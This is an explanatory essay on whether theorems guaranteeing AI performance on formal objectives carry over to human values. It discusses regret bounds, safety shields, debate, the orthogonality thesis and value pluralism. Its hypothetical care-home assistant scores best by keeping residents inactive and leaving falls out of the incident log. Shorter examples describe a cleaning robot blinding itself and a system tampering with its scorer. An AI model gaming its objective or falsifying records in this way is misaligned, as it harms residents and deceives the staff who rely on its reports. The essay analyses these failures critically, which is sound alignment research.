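# Do alignment guarantees for formal objectives extend to human values?

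## What an alignment guarantee promises, and which goals are hard to formalise

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to do what people want. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a system and testing it for misbehaviour. A smaller body of work looks for guarantees, which are theorems that a method does well on an objective, or never violates a condition, as long as certain assumptions hold. These theorems usually need a formal objective, meaning a goal stated as a mathematical function or logical condition, so that every outcome has a definite score or verdict. Nobody has stated human values in that form. Researchers still disagree about whether any guarantee proved for formal objectives transfers, meaning that it also holds for human values.

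### The parts of a guarantee

Many of the relevant theorems come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. A policy is a rule that determines what the system does in each situation. The usual measure of performance is regret, which *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) defines as the expected score of the best policy for an environment minus the system's expected score in that environment.

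Zamir, Boone and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Log Gap*, prove a typical regret bound. Their learner plays K episodes of H steps each. At every step it is in one of S states, picks one of A actions, collects a reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state with a probability it does not know. They define regret as

$$\mathrm{Reg}(K)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(V^{*}(s^{k})-V^{\pi_k}(s^{k})\right)$$

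Here $s^k$ is the state in which episode k starts, $V^{*}(s^k)$ is the total reward that the best policy would collect from there on average, and $V^{\pi_k}(s^k)$ is the average total for the policy the learner actually plays. The theorem is that, once K is large enough,

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Reg}(K)]\le C\sqrt{H^{3}SAK}$$

for some fixed constant C. In words, the total shortfall grows only with the square root of the number of episodes, so the average shortfall per episode shrinks towards zero, and playing four times as many episodes halves the limit on it. Earlier work had shown that no algorithm can beat this rate on every environment of the given size.

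The theorem has four parts, and any guarantee needs some version of each: a class of objectives, a class of environments, a method and a bound. The objectives are all reward functions that give a number between 0 and 1 to each combination of step, state and action. The environments are all those with S states, A actions and H steps. The method is an algorithm that adds a bonus to actions it has seldom tried. The bound is the right-hand side of the inequality. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, uses the term "maximum regret" for the quantity that such a bound limits, which is the worst-case regret over a class of environments.

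Consider a task with 100 steps, 1,000 states and 10 actions. Ignoring the constant, the bound on the average shortfall falls to one per cent of the maximum score after about ten billion episodes. The reward function for this task has a million entries. In Zamir and colleagues' setup, someone else specifies all of them in advance, and the learner only has to discover how the world works.

### Conditions and judges

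A regret bound guarantees near-optimal performance. Other theorems guarantee that a system will keep to a stated condition, regardless of how well it performs otherwise. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs a shield, a filter that limits which actions a learning system may choose. The designer writes the condition in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements such as "this never happens" or "this holds until that happens", and sets the largest acceptable probability of a violation. The method uses sampled data to calculate a range for each unknown probability in the environment, wide enough to contain the true value with high confidence. It then plans as if an adversary could pick the worst value in every range. The system starts with a budget of violation risk, and the shield allows only choices whose worst-case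 expected budget at the next step fits within what is left.

The proof shows that the shield admits exactly the policies that are safe in the worst case. Here "never" means "with no more than the chosen probability, unless the sample was badly unrepresentative", which is still a strong guarantee. But the formula is built from basic propositions, and somebody must label the states in which each one is true. For example, a formula that forbids harm has no effect until the harmful states are labelled.

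Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, define correctness by a human's judgement instead of a formula for the goal. One of their examples is an AI system that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions and no expert has time to read every draft. Older theorems about checking a powerful computer's work apply only to tasks with mathematically precise definitions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat human judgement as an oracle, a source of answers that are assumed correct without any account of how the human reaches them. This means that the human's mistakes also count as correct. Two AI systems argue over a long chain of reasoning, and the verifier asks the human only a small, fixed number of questions. Under the theorem's assumptions, an honest debater wins with probability above one half, even against an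 opponent with unlimited computing power.

### Three ways for a goal to be hard

People who call human values "hard to formalise" can mean at least three things, and these come apart.

A goal can be hard to write down. Nobody can give a formula for what a cow looks like in a photograph, though anyone can check an answer at a glance and people agree on what is a cow. A goal can also be difficult or impossible to check. "Residents of this home live as long as possible" is simple to state but takes decades to measure. Finally, people can disagree about the goal itself. A program could easily count the glasses of wine that a care home serves, but families would still disagree about whether the number should go up or down. On this last difficulty, *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) argues that human values define no unique, static target, and cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's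 list of rival targets, which range from instructions to values.

The standard way around the first difficulty is to train a reward model, a learned function that predicts how people would rate an outcome or answer. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes such a model as a proxy for human preferences, an objective used in place of the one people mean. The theorems apply to the reward model because it is the explicit function that a learning algorithm needs, but they don't establish whether this proxy matches what people want.

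Four goals show how far the difficulties can vary.

| Goal | Writing it down | Checking it | Agreement about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winning at chess | The rules do it | Immediate, once the game ends | Complete |
| A machine-checked proof | Possible, with care over the statement | Cheap for a computer | Nearly complete |
| Curing a disease | Partial: cured for how long, and with what side effects? | Often years of trials | Broad, with quarrels over trade-offs |
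| Living well | Nobody has done it | Perhaps a lifetime, perhaps never | Deep disagreement |

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, call mathematics an exceptional case. If the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound program checks the proof, then the criterion for success is the same as what people want. (A mathematician can still misstate the theorem, hence the caution in the table.) They contrast this with a self-driving car that should drive safely and comfortably. Suppose the car learns by imitating human drivers. One model may copy them more closely than another on wide, empty roads and respond far worse to hazards, yet still score better on the training measure because hazards are rare. The standard theorems of learning theory link performance on the training examples to performance on new examples under the same measure, but, as Shalev-Shwartz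 and Shashua point out, they do not establish that a good score on that measure achieves the true objective.

The alignment researcher Jessica Taylor has proposed a rough test of how easily a task can be checked. A task has a readily available "ground truth" if people could score the quality of the system's output with less than about two weeks of labour. Chess and proofs pass. Many contracts would too, since a lawyer can read one in a few days, even though no formula for a good contract exists. Developing a cure usually fails the test, and living well certainly does. The two-week line is arbitrary, and Taylor acknowledged that the category looks a little odd, but the test is useful because it depends on how much work feedback takes, whether or not anyone can write the goal down. Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, has warned of a gap between how well AI systems will serve easy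 values and hard ones, and that gap depends on how easily people can provide feedback.

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) draw a similar distinction in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, where they sort accidents by where the design went wrong. Sometimes the designer has specified the wrong objective. A cleaning robot rewarded for an office free of visible mess might switch off its own vision, or it might knock over a vase because the objective left vases out. Sometimes the designer has the right objective, or at least a way to evaluate it, but cannot practically use it often. The robot should throw away sweet wrappers and put stray phones aside, but it would be impractical for it to ask the whole office about every object on the floor.

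Better theorems can help when an objective is merely hard to evaluate, but not when it is wrong. A wrong objective leads to harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data", as Amodei and colleagues put it, so even a regret bound of zero would not prevent the harm. The debate result is an attempt to make evaluation easier by asking a human only a small fixed number of questions. Amodei and colleagues also list accidents that happen although the objective is correct, because the system learned from poor data or explored recklessly, for instance by pushing a wet mop into an electrical socket.

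### A care home with few recorded falls

Suppose an AI assistant in a care home plans the residents' days, advises staff on who should walk and when, and drafts the incident log. Its purpose is to help the residents live well, but its formal objective is to keep the number of recorded falls low. That objective seems reasonable because a program can count log entries, counting them takes little computation, and almost everyone wants fewer falls.

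Human staff already face this trade-off. In *Resident-, family-, and staff-identified goals for rehabilitation of long-term care residents*, an interview study, one care worker asked, "How do you balance fall prevention with quality of life?" Participants also observed that physical function often gives way to safety when fall prevention is the main goal. Mc Ardle, Taylor and colleagues (2025) quantified part of this trade-off in *Rethinking the relationship between ambulatory activity and falls in long-term care* by measuring the daily steps of 276 residents of New Zealand homes and tracking their falls. For the more able residents, the model predicts 1.0 falls a year at 2,000 steps a day and 1.53 at 6,000, but almost no change in falls that cause injury (0.28 against 0.30).

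Sitting still also causes harm that the log does not record. Nicoli, Costa e Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Mobility in Hospitalised Older Adults*, cite measurements of acutely ill older patients in hospital, who each day spent 17 hours lying down and took 728 steps, against a recommended minimum of 4,600. They list functional and cognitive decline, more falls and fractures, and death among the consequences of prolonged immobility. In their earlier review of 35 works on "safe mobility", they found no single clear definition of the term, so even this small part of living well is hard to formalise.

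A count of recorded falls can also miss falls that happened. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury*, a review by the inspector general of the US health department, found that homes left out 43 percent of the falls that seriously injured residents on Medicare, the public insurance programme, and put them in hospital. The homes with the lowest published fall rates were the least likely to have reported these falls.

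Put these figures together for one of the more able residents, and suppose the assistant can choose among four policies.

| Policy | Falls a year | Recorded falls a year |
|---|---|---|
| Encourage walking, log every fall | 1.53 | 1.53 |
| Discourage walking, log every fall | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Encourage walking, leave out 43% of falls | 1.53 | 0.87 |
| Discourage walking, leave out 43% of falls | 1.00 | 0.57 |

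This example is only an illustration. The American figure covers only serious falls, and the New Zealand study was observational, so telling a resident to sit down might not have the predicted effect. The important result is the ranking of the policies. The last policy is optimal for the formal objective, with zero regret, but it leaves the resident inactive and the record false. The first policy, which most residents and their families would probably choose, has the largest regret of the four, at 0.96 recorded falls a year. With these options, a theorem that the assistant's regret will become small implies that the assistant will settle on the last policy.

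The other promises have the same problem with this target. A shield against recorded falls would allow a policy of keeping residents in bed if it met the risk limit, and a judge who saw only the log would approve of it. But Mc Ardle and colleagues found no rise in falls with more walking among the less able residents, about three quarters of the sample, so for them the objective and its purpose might not conflict over walking.

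### Which assumptions fail, and for which goals

Guarantees may still be worth something for goals people care about. Some of their assumptions are doubtful for every goal, including formal ones. To judge whether a guarantee extends to human values, we need to separate the assumptions that hold for a formal objective but fail for human values from those that fail for both.

The bound of Zamir and colleagues illustrates both kinds of failure. It requires a reward function as input, which "few recorded falls" provides and "the residents live well" does not, so this failure is specific to human values. The bound also requires a fresh start at every episode, which a care home cannot give, because a resident who breaks a hip in one episode still has the injury in the next. Kosoy shows why this requirement matters with a world of two states. One action earns a reward of 1 at every step for as long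 as the system keeps choosing it, and the other leads to a trap, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second world the two actions swap roles. A learner that does not know which world it is in cannot do well in both, whatever its algorithm. Kosoy recovers a regret bound by adding an adviser who knows enough to avoid traps and to whom the system can hand over risky decisions. Traps would be just as serious a problem for a factory whose only goal was to make paperclips, so they do not count against transfer from formal objectives to human values.

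Other assumptions are harder to classify. For example, the regret bound and the shield both rely on a list of states drawn up beforehand. That list is almost guaranteed to be adequate for recorded falls, because it includes the log. But it may omit a resident's loneliness, in which case no reward function over those states can take loneliness into account.

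## The argument that a guarantee for any objective covers human values

A theorem that holds for every objective in a class also holds for human values if they belong to that class, even when nobody knows which member they are. Similarly, the proof that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes covers numbers that nobody has ever written down.

### A theorem for every reward function

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) proves one such theorem for the setting of the regret bound above, with S states, A actions and episodes of H steps. The learner first explores without any reward and records which states follow from which actions. It then receives a reward function and has to compute a policy from those records alone. After enough exploration, the policy is very likely to be close to optimal for any reward function in the class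 that the regret bound covers. This guarantee holds for any number of such functions, even if an adversary designs them.

The number of episodes needed grows in proportion to S²A/ε², where ε is the shortfall that the designer will accept. A learner that knows its reward function in advance needs only about SA/ε². With 1,000 states, covering every objective therefore takes roughly a thousand times as much exploration, and Jin and colleagues proved that no method can avoid this extra factor. But the number of episodes does not depend on how complicated the objective is, so complicated human values would not require more of them. A reward function with a million unrelated entries needs no more data than one that counts falls.

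The difficulty of choosing objectives partly motivated this research. *Adaptive Reward-Free Exploration* (2020) points out that people often handcraft reward functions, find them hard to design, and end up training for several in succession. In the care home, staff could try "few recorded falls" as an objective, notice that the residents now sit all day, and write a better one without collecting new data. *Online Sub-Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2021) extends the approach to learners that generalise between states, so the environment can have too many states to list.

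However, like the regret bound, the method needs the reward function as an input. The theorem about primes covers a number in a sealed envelope, but nobody can factorise that number without opening the envelope. Likewise, Jin and colleagues' theorem implies that their method would find a good policy for human values if somebody supplied those values as the reward function, but it does not imply this when somebody supplies a different reward function.

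The exploration phase also raises the earlier problem of traps. The algorithm takes each state in turn, sets up a temporary reward for reaching it, and learns to reach it as often as possible. In a care home, those states include one where a resident is on the floor with a broken hip.

### Whether any goal can go with any level of intelligence

The transfer argument also assumes that a highly capable system could pursue the right objective if somebody had it. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends a claim of this kind, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, which he argues can serve any purpose. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory for a complex goal, and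 a system that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

People usually cite the thesis as a warning. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), for example, uses it to explain why high capability does not guarantee that a system will care about human welfare. In the transfer argument, the same independence between capability and goals is a reason for reassurance. If a system could be brilliant at making paperclips, perhaps it could be just as brilliant at helping people live well.

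In *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry in the online alignment encyclopaedia Arbital, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and his fellow editors distinguish a weak and a strong form of the thesis. They imagine aliens who pay a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special difficulty working out how to make a lot of paperclips. The weak form is that, because the goal is tractable, there could be an agent that pursues it without being paid. The strong form adds that this agent need not be any more complicated or less efficient than the goal itself requires. Neither form applies to goals that nobody could work out how to achieve, such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

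Transfer requires the strong form, under which pursuing human values involves no difficulty beyond that of the values themselves. The weak form only implies that a suitable agent exists among all possible designs. The argument also needs what Arbital lists separately as "value loadability", which means that at least one feasible development method lets people choose what the system values. Bostrom makes the same distinction in a footnote, where he warns that the thesis does not make it easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a human-respecting goal.

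The best evidence for the thesis comes from idealised agents with vast computing power. Researchers have written formulas for such agents in which the goal can be chosen freely, so intelligence does not determine the goals of agents in that class. It is less clear whether goals can be chosen as freely in efficient systems that could be built. In the discussion below the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky defends 99 per cent confidence in the thesis, and Christiano replies that this is far too high. Christiano thinks that if the thesis fails, it is much more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips. One possible reason is that useful algorithms may work best on goals that a system can read directly from its sensors, so that any other goal carries a permanent overhead.

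Christiano does not think a small overhead would be a disaster. In his toy model, two projects race, and each project's productivity varies randomly by a factor of about two. A five per cent handicap then lowers a project's chance of winning from 50 to about 48 per cent. On these numbers, the strong form could be slightly false without weakening the argument for transfer much.

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects instead that the claim that few pairings of intelligence and motivation are impossible is easily misread as saying that all pairings are about equally likely. The difference matters for predicting what AI systems will want by default, but it matters less here, because if a designer really can choose the goal, it need not be likely to arise by chance.

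Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, rejects the thesis for today's language models, arguing that they absorb human values along with knowledge from human text. This concerns how one kind of system acquires values, so Bostrom's claim about possible agents could still be true. Heylighen also argues that so many variables interact in the real world that no physical computer could evaluate a complete utility function, the formal measure of how good each outcome is. This is a more serious challenge, because human values might then not count as a tractable goal, in which case neither form of the thesis would cover them. But that conclusion seems hasty, since chess programs beat the best humans with approximations even though no computer can evaluate every line of play. Human values may also allow useful approximations, provided that the errors do little damage.

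### How much a small error costs

A short calculation supports the idea that small errors do little damage. Let $U(\pi)$ be how good policy π is on average according to people's values, and let $\hat U(\pi)$ be its average score on the written objective. Suppose these two numbers differ by at most ε for every policy. Let $\pi^{*}$ be the policy that is truly best and $\hat\pi$ the one that the system chooses, and suppose that the system plans well enough to come within η of the highest possible written score. Then

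$$U(\pi^{*})-U(\hat\pi)=\underbrace{[U(\pi^{*})-\hat U(\pi^{*})]}_{\text{at most }\varepsilon}+\underbrace{[\hat U(\pi^{*})-\hat U(\hat\pi)]}_{\text{at most }\eta}+\underbrace{[\hat U(\hat\pi)-U(\hat\pi)]}_{\text{at most }\varepsilon}\le 2\varepsilon+\eta$$

The best policy may score ε too low on the written objective and the chosen one ε too high, and imperfect planning may add a further loss of η.

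Suppose the care home scores policies from 0 to 100, with ε = 2 and η = 1. The loss is then at most 5 points. For example, policy A may be truly worth 80 but have a written score of 78, while policy B is truly worth 75 but has a written score of 77. A planner that accepts any policy within 1 point of the top written score may choose B, and the loss is then exactly 5.

This is the most encouraging part of the case for transfer, because nobody has to write down human values perfectly. Halving the error in the objective halves its contribution to the loss. A simple way to meet the condition is to keep the written reward close to the true one for every state and action. If they are always within 0.01 of each other, their totals over 100 steps differ by at most 1 under any policy.

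The bound requires the written objective to be close to the true value for every policy. Suppose we add a policy C, which keeps residents in bed and falsifies the log. Its true value is 10, but its written score is 95. The written objective is still within 2 points of the true value for every other policy, but the planner now chooses C and the residents lose 70 points. An objective whose errors are small only on average does not meet the condition.

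The calculation uses the written objective's error at only two policies, the best one and the chosen one. But nobody knows in advance which policy is best, and the choice depends on the written objective, including its errors. Requiring the written objective to be accurate for every policy is the straightforward way to cover both.

Jin and colleagues' proof has the same structure, except that the reward function is exact and the error lies in the learner's model of the world. Their key lemma is that, for any reward function and any policy, the value calculated from the exploration data is within ε of the real value. Two errors of this size, plus a planning error of at most ε, give a total loss of at most 3ε. If the world model and the objective are both slightly wrong, the errors add up, and the bound becomes

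$$2(\varepsilon_{\text{world}}+\varepsilon_{\text{objective}})+\eta$$

About four times as many exploration episodes will halve the first error, but no amount of exploration reduces the second, because the exploration data contain no information about what people value.

The lemma holds for every policy partly because the learner can ignore states that are very hard to reach. Rewards never exceed 1 per step, so a state that every policy is very unlikely to reach can hardly affect the total. This may suit human values badly. If the scale from 0 to 1 has to include a catastrophe, the difference between a good and a bad day in the care home might take up only a thousandth of it. To tell those days apart, the designer would have to make ε a thousand times smaller, which requires about a million times as many episodes. Human values would still belong to the class and the guarantee would still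 be true, but the exploration would take too many episodes to be practical.

### Studying a simpler problem first

Researchers can work on guarantees before anyone can write down human values by studying simple goals. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit research group, described this method in *MIRI's Approach* (2015). MIRI chose its problems by asking what it still couldn't solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example if it had enormous computing power and a goal as simple as making diamond.

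Soares separated problems that people could solve by brute force from problems that they could not. Suppose an indestructible box displays pictures and questions about them, then scores the answers. A program with enough computing power could treat every possible program up to some length as a theory of the box, discard those that don't fit the evidence, and give whatever answers the remaining theories predict will score best. The box has to be indestructible because otherwise the best plan might be to open it and fix the score at the maximum. So brute force works when something outside the system gives it a definite score that it cannot tamper with.

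His main precedent is chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that a celebrated chess-playing machine was a hoax, but he also believed that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 Claude Shannon explained how a computer could play perfectly by searching the tree of possible moves and replies. By Soares's count, it took another forty-six years to get to Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion. Deep Blue never searched the whole tree, but its designers relied on the concept. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, add that it would be hard to justify confidence in a chess shortcut before understanding the search it approximates.

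Probability theory is the other precedent. For hundreds of years, people who tried to formalise their intuitions about chance ended up with contradictions. Andrey Kolmogorov and others then gave the subject firm foundations, and AI researchers now use it constantly, although nobody builds a perfect probabilistic reasoner. This seems the more relevant of the two cases because Kolmogorov had to formalise an idea that people knew only by intuition, while Shannon already had an exact definition of checkmate.

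Still, Soares chose cases that turned out well. In the discussion below the essay, he predicted that a programmer from the future could explain how to set up a system that builds models of the world. He also mentioned a rival answer, that the programmer had just trained a big neural network for a long time. That answer is much closer to how developers have since built the leading systems. A commenter replied that expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, had dominated many practical fields for decades despite better theory, until trained neural networks began to replace them.

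The method relies on the fact that anyone who solves a harder problem has also solved any simpler problem it contains as a special case. Failure on the simpler problem therefore implies failure on the harder one, but success on the simpler problem does not imply success on the harder one. In *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) reasons in the same direction as Soares, arguing that if something is already inefficient for ideal agents, people should avoid it with real ones.

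Success with diamonds would not establish success with human values, and Soares and Fallenstein do not argue that it would. They distinguish three challenges: designing an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, formally specifying beneficial goals, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers correct their mistakes. A theorem that covers every objective is much stronger evidence than success with one simple goal, but it still leaves open how to specify beneficial goals.

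Christiano has questioned whether even failure is informative. Jessica Taylor reports his view that research starting from ideal agents leads to problems such as decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose, and that nobody has given a clear argument that these are parts of the real problem. An AI system might serve a person's current aims without a solution to decision theory, since the person may not have one either. Taylor also reports that someone on MIRI's side would likely reply that "current aims" is vague and that the same confusions may return when someone tries to make it precise.

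Christiano's objection is a good one because simplifying a problem can also remove things that make it easier to solve. Staff can correct the care-home assistant every day, but nobody would be there to correct a machine that converts the universe into diamond. Somebody might therefore fail to design the diamond machine and still build a decent assistant. Another commenter on Soares's essay argued similarly that assuming unlimited computing power may direct researchers' attention to the wrong solutions. Soares had answered an earlier version of this worry by pointing out that one can always leave spare computing power unused. That is true, but the assumption could still affect which solutions researchers look for.

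### What a proof is worth when its assumptions are uncertain

Kosoy gives a more modest defence of guarantees in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) by comparing them with cryptography. Cryptographers prove that a protocol is secure within a mathematical model. Some uncertainty remains, but the proof reduces the question of security to whether the model's assumptions are true. Kosoy prefers this to a chain of informal steps, any of which may be wrong or hide an assumption. Kosoy also warns that a provably secure protocol will not protect someone who uses their birthday as a password. Similarly, people would have to check that an AI system meets the assumptions of its proof, which might take knowledge of physics or cognitive science.

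Recent events in a neighbouring field show both the value and the limits of this approach. The exponential time hypothesis concerns puzzles with many on-off switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a setting for each, and at least one of the three must be in its named setting. The hypothesis was that the time needed to decide whether any arrangement satisfies all the rules must, in the worst case, grow exponentially with the number of switches. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999, and it supported work in computer science for nearly thirty years, according to 许 (2026) in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, a report in *China Science Daily*. In October 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI posted proofs that it is false, as Cook (2026) explained at the time in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*. Within about a month there was a simpler refutation,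 which Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH*.

Theorems of the form "if the hypothesis is true, this problem is hard" are still valid, but they no longer give a reason to think that the problem is hard. This supports Kosoy's case for explicit assumptions, because researchers can tell which results depended on the hypothesis. However, the hypothesis was precise enough for a single algorithm to refute it. The assumption that a written objective is within ε of human values for every policy is harder to test. One disastrous policy with a high written score would be good evidence against it, but people would have to recognise the policy as disastrous without a formula for the true objective to check against. A proof that relies on this assumption reduces alignment to a question that nobody yet knows how to test properly.

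### The assumptions that the argument needs

For a guarantee about every objective to protect what people value, at least the following must hold:

- **There is a target.** Human values, or some acceptable version of them, give each policy a definite score.
- **The target belongs to the theorem's class.** For Jin and colleagues, this means a sum of rewards between 0 and 1 that depend only on the step, state and action, with states that include everything people care about.
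- **Somebody can supply it.** The written objective must be within a small ε of the target for every policy, including policies that nobody has thought of.
- **Developers can load it.** Some practical method must produce a capable system that pursues the written objective, without a prohibitive loss of efficiency.
- **Planning works.** The system must come within η of the best written score. This is a demand on any objective, formal or not.
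- **The environment is suitable.** Usually this means no irreversible mistakes, and a real world that matches one of the possibilities the learner considers. Kosoy lists both as open problems, whatever the objective.
- **The real system matches the model in the proof.** The Alignment Project of AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, lists several ways in which a learning algorithm that worked in one setting can fail in another, among them a shift in its inputs, an adversary's worst-case prompt and the emergence of a hidden optimiser.

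## Whether human values can be written as an objective at all

The argument that guarantees for formal objectives extend to human values assumes that human values, or some acceptable version of them, give each policy a definite score. Several critics doubt that any version could. If the critics are right, a theorem about every objective could still be true, but it would not apply to human values.

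### The specification trap

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed formal statement of values is enough to keep an AI system aligned as it becomes more capable and autonomous. The argument's premises are the is-ought gap, value pluralism and the "extended frame problem".

David Hume observed that facts alone never entail a conclusion about what anyone ought to do, a problem known as the is-ought gap. AI developers mostly have facts, such as records of what people chose or how they ranked two answers. Suppose a care-home resident picks the armchair over a walk in the garden. She may love the armchair, be copying her neighbour, or be mistaken about the weather. The record is the same in each case, and more records of the same kind would not establish whether sitting is good for her. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, likewise argues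 that an AI system cannot become ethical just by learning from people's choices, because people can be mistaken in what they do and believe.

This is a good objection to deriving the target from data alone, but it doesn't show that there is no target. Somebody can add a moral assumption, such as that residents have the final say over their own comfort, and use the data to work out the details. Spizzirri replies that this only moves the gap, because the data cannot justify the added assumption. That is true, so somebody has to choose the assumption and defend it on moral grounds.

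Value pluralism is the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values have no common measure. On Spizzirri's reading, no correct weights exist for these values.

The original frame problem was how a reasoning system can work out what an action changes and what it leaves alone. Spizzirri extends it to values, arguing that any fixed statement of them will fail to fit situations that the AI system itself creates. For example, developers might train an assistant to obtain consent, defined as explicit approval. Users then come to trust the assistant so much that they approve things they would once have refused. Approval and free choice no longer go together, and the original rule does not settle which one matters. Spizzirri thinks new data would not fix this, because people would still express their preferences in the old vocabulary.

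Each difficulty has a known workaround, such as collecting richer data, keeping several objectives instead of one, or updating the system regularly. Spizzirri's central claim is that these workarounds undermine one another. Richer data will record people's conflicting values without resolving the conflict. A system with several objectives still needs a weight for each one, which no data can establish, and the meaning of the objectives may change as the system changes the world.

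Even so, Spizzirri explicitly does not claim that values cannot be formally represented, and allows that some undiscovered fixed approach might avoid all three problems. Spizzirri criticizes closure, the point at which a specification stops responding to the process it governs, but considers closed specifications often adequate for limited tools under outside supervision. Regular updates are an improvement, but the system still pursues a fixed target between them. Such updates would take few resources with Jin and colleagues' method, but each new reward function would be a fixed target while in use.

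Spizzirri would prefer a system whose values and concepts develop through continuing contact with people, but admits that nobody knows whether this can be done. A guarantee for such a system would also need a different kind of theorem, because a regret bound compares policies by one stated objective.

### Values without a common scale

Of the three premises, pluralism gives the strongest reason to doubt that a target exists. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a person who can either stay in a democracy and face a severe risk of poverty, or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option without thinking them equally good, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call a preferential gap.

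To see how a gap differs from a tie, let S be staying, M moving, and M⁺ moving with a slightly higher salary. She prefers M⁺ to M, but a little extra money doesn't settle the question of political freedom, so she still cannot rank M⁺ against S. Now suppose that a utility function u gives every option a number. She prefers neither S nor M, so the two must have the same number. But then

$$u(M^{+})>u(M)=u(S)$$

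which implies that she prefers M⁺ to S, and she does not. No utility function can describe her preferences exactly.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite two empirical studies as evidence that people have preferential gaps, and conclude that a utility function is at best an approximation of human preferences. They add that people are usually willing to trade their values off against each other within a single task. A system that schedules breakfast may therefore never encounter a preferential gap, but one that advises people on emigration certainly will.

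The reward functions in the theorems are narrower still, because they cannot penalise a broken promise unless the current state includes a record of the promise. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that a utility function can represent any preferences that satisfy certain axioms. But *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* points out that several of the theorem's assumptions fail in reinforcement learning, so the theorem does not show that rewards of this kind can express every reasonable preference.

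Gabriel also doubts what he calls the "simple thesis" that researchers can solve the technical problem first and load whatever values they like later. Reinforcement learning has the same structure as moral theories that maximise some good, such as utilitarianism. It is less clear how to fit reinforcement learning to theories that give people rights no total benefit can override. A theorem that covers every reward function may therefore still leave out some moral views.

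### Whether rational agents need complete preferences

Some researchers defend the assumption that people have a utility function. Kosoy's programme relies on something like it, since *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a hypothetical protocol designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. One defence is that no choice could be right or wrong unless people were imperfectly pursuing some real values. But a partial ranking is enough to make some choices right or wrong. The woman in the example makes a mistake if she takes M when M⁺ is on offer, even though she cannot rank either of them against S.

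Another defence is that incomplete preferences lead to avoidable losses. Suppose an agent holds M⁺ and somebody offers S in exchange. It has no preference between them, so it may accept. It may then accept M in exchange for S for the same reason, and has now moved from M⁺ to M, which it considers worse. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines an argument of this kind for expecting advanced AI to behave as if it maximised expected utility, which is utility averaged over the possible outcomes according to their probabilities. (Bales himself is sceptical. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues report his view that behaving this way can be costly and bring limited benefits.)

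The agent can avoid the loss without completing its preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a reply by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, in which the agent refuses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. Once it has given up M⁺, it may keep S but must refuse M. EJT, in *There are no coherence theorems*, denies that any theorem shows that an agent must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing strategies that are worse than an available alternative. *Why Not Subagents?* counters by treating an agent with incomplete preferences as a market of subagents, each with its own utility function. The subagents would make contracts with one another that complete the agent's preferences.

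This dispute matters a lot for predicting how advanced AI systems will behave, but less for whether human values provide a target. Even if an AI system completed its own preferences, the woman's would still be incomplete, and the system would be filling the gap on her behalf. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry that a system built to treat certain careers or social structures as best might steer people towards them before those people have formed a preference.

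### A guarantee for partly ordered values

Incommensurable values still allow some comparisons, because a policy that is better in every respect is better overall. Jin and colleagues' lemma is strong enough to use this fact. Suppose the designer keeps separate reward functions for safety, freedom and company. By the lemma, every policy's estimated score is very likely to be within ε of its true score on all of them at once. Let $U_i(\pi)$ be the true score of policy π on the i-th function and $\hat U_i(\pi)$ the estimate, and suppose the planner chooses a policy $\hat\pi$ such that no other policy has a higher estimate on every function. If some policy π′ were truly better by more than 2ε on every function, then for each i

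$$\hat U_i(\pi')\ge U_i(\pi')-\varepsilon>U_i(\hat\pi)+\varepsilon\ge\hat U_i(\hat\pi)$$

This contradicts the way the planner chose $\hat\pi$. So no policy beats $\hat\pi$ by more than 2ε in every respect, and the proof doesn't require weighing one value against another.

This guarantee is weak. Keeping residents in bed may lead to fewer falls than any other policy. No other policy would then beat it in every respect, so the guarantee would allow it. To exclude it, the designer would have to set a minimum for freedom or company, and the exploration data doesn't determine what that minimum should be.

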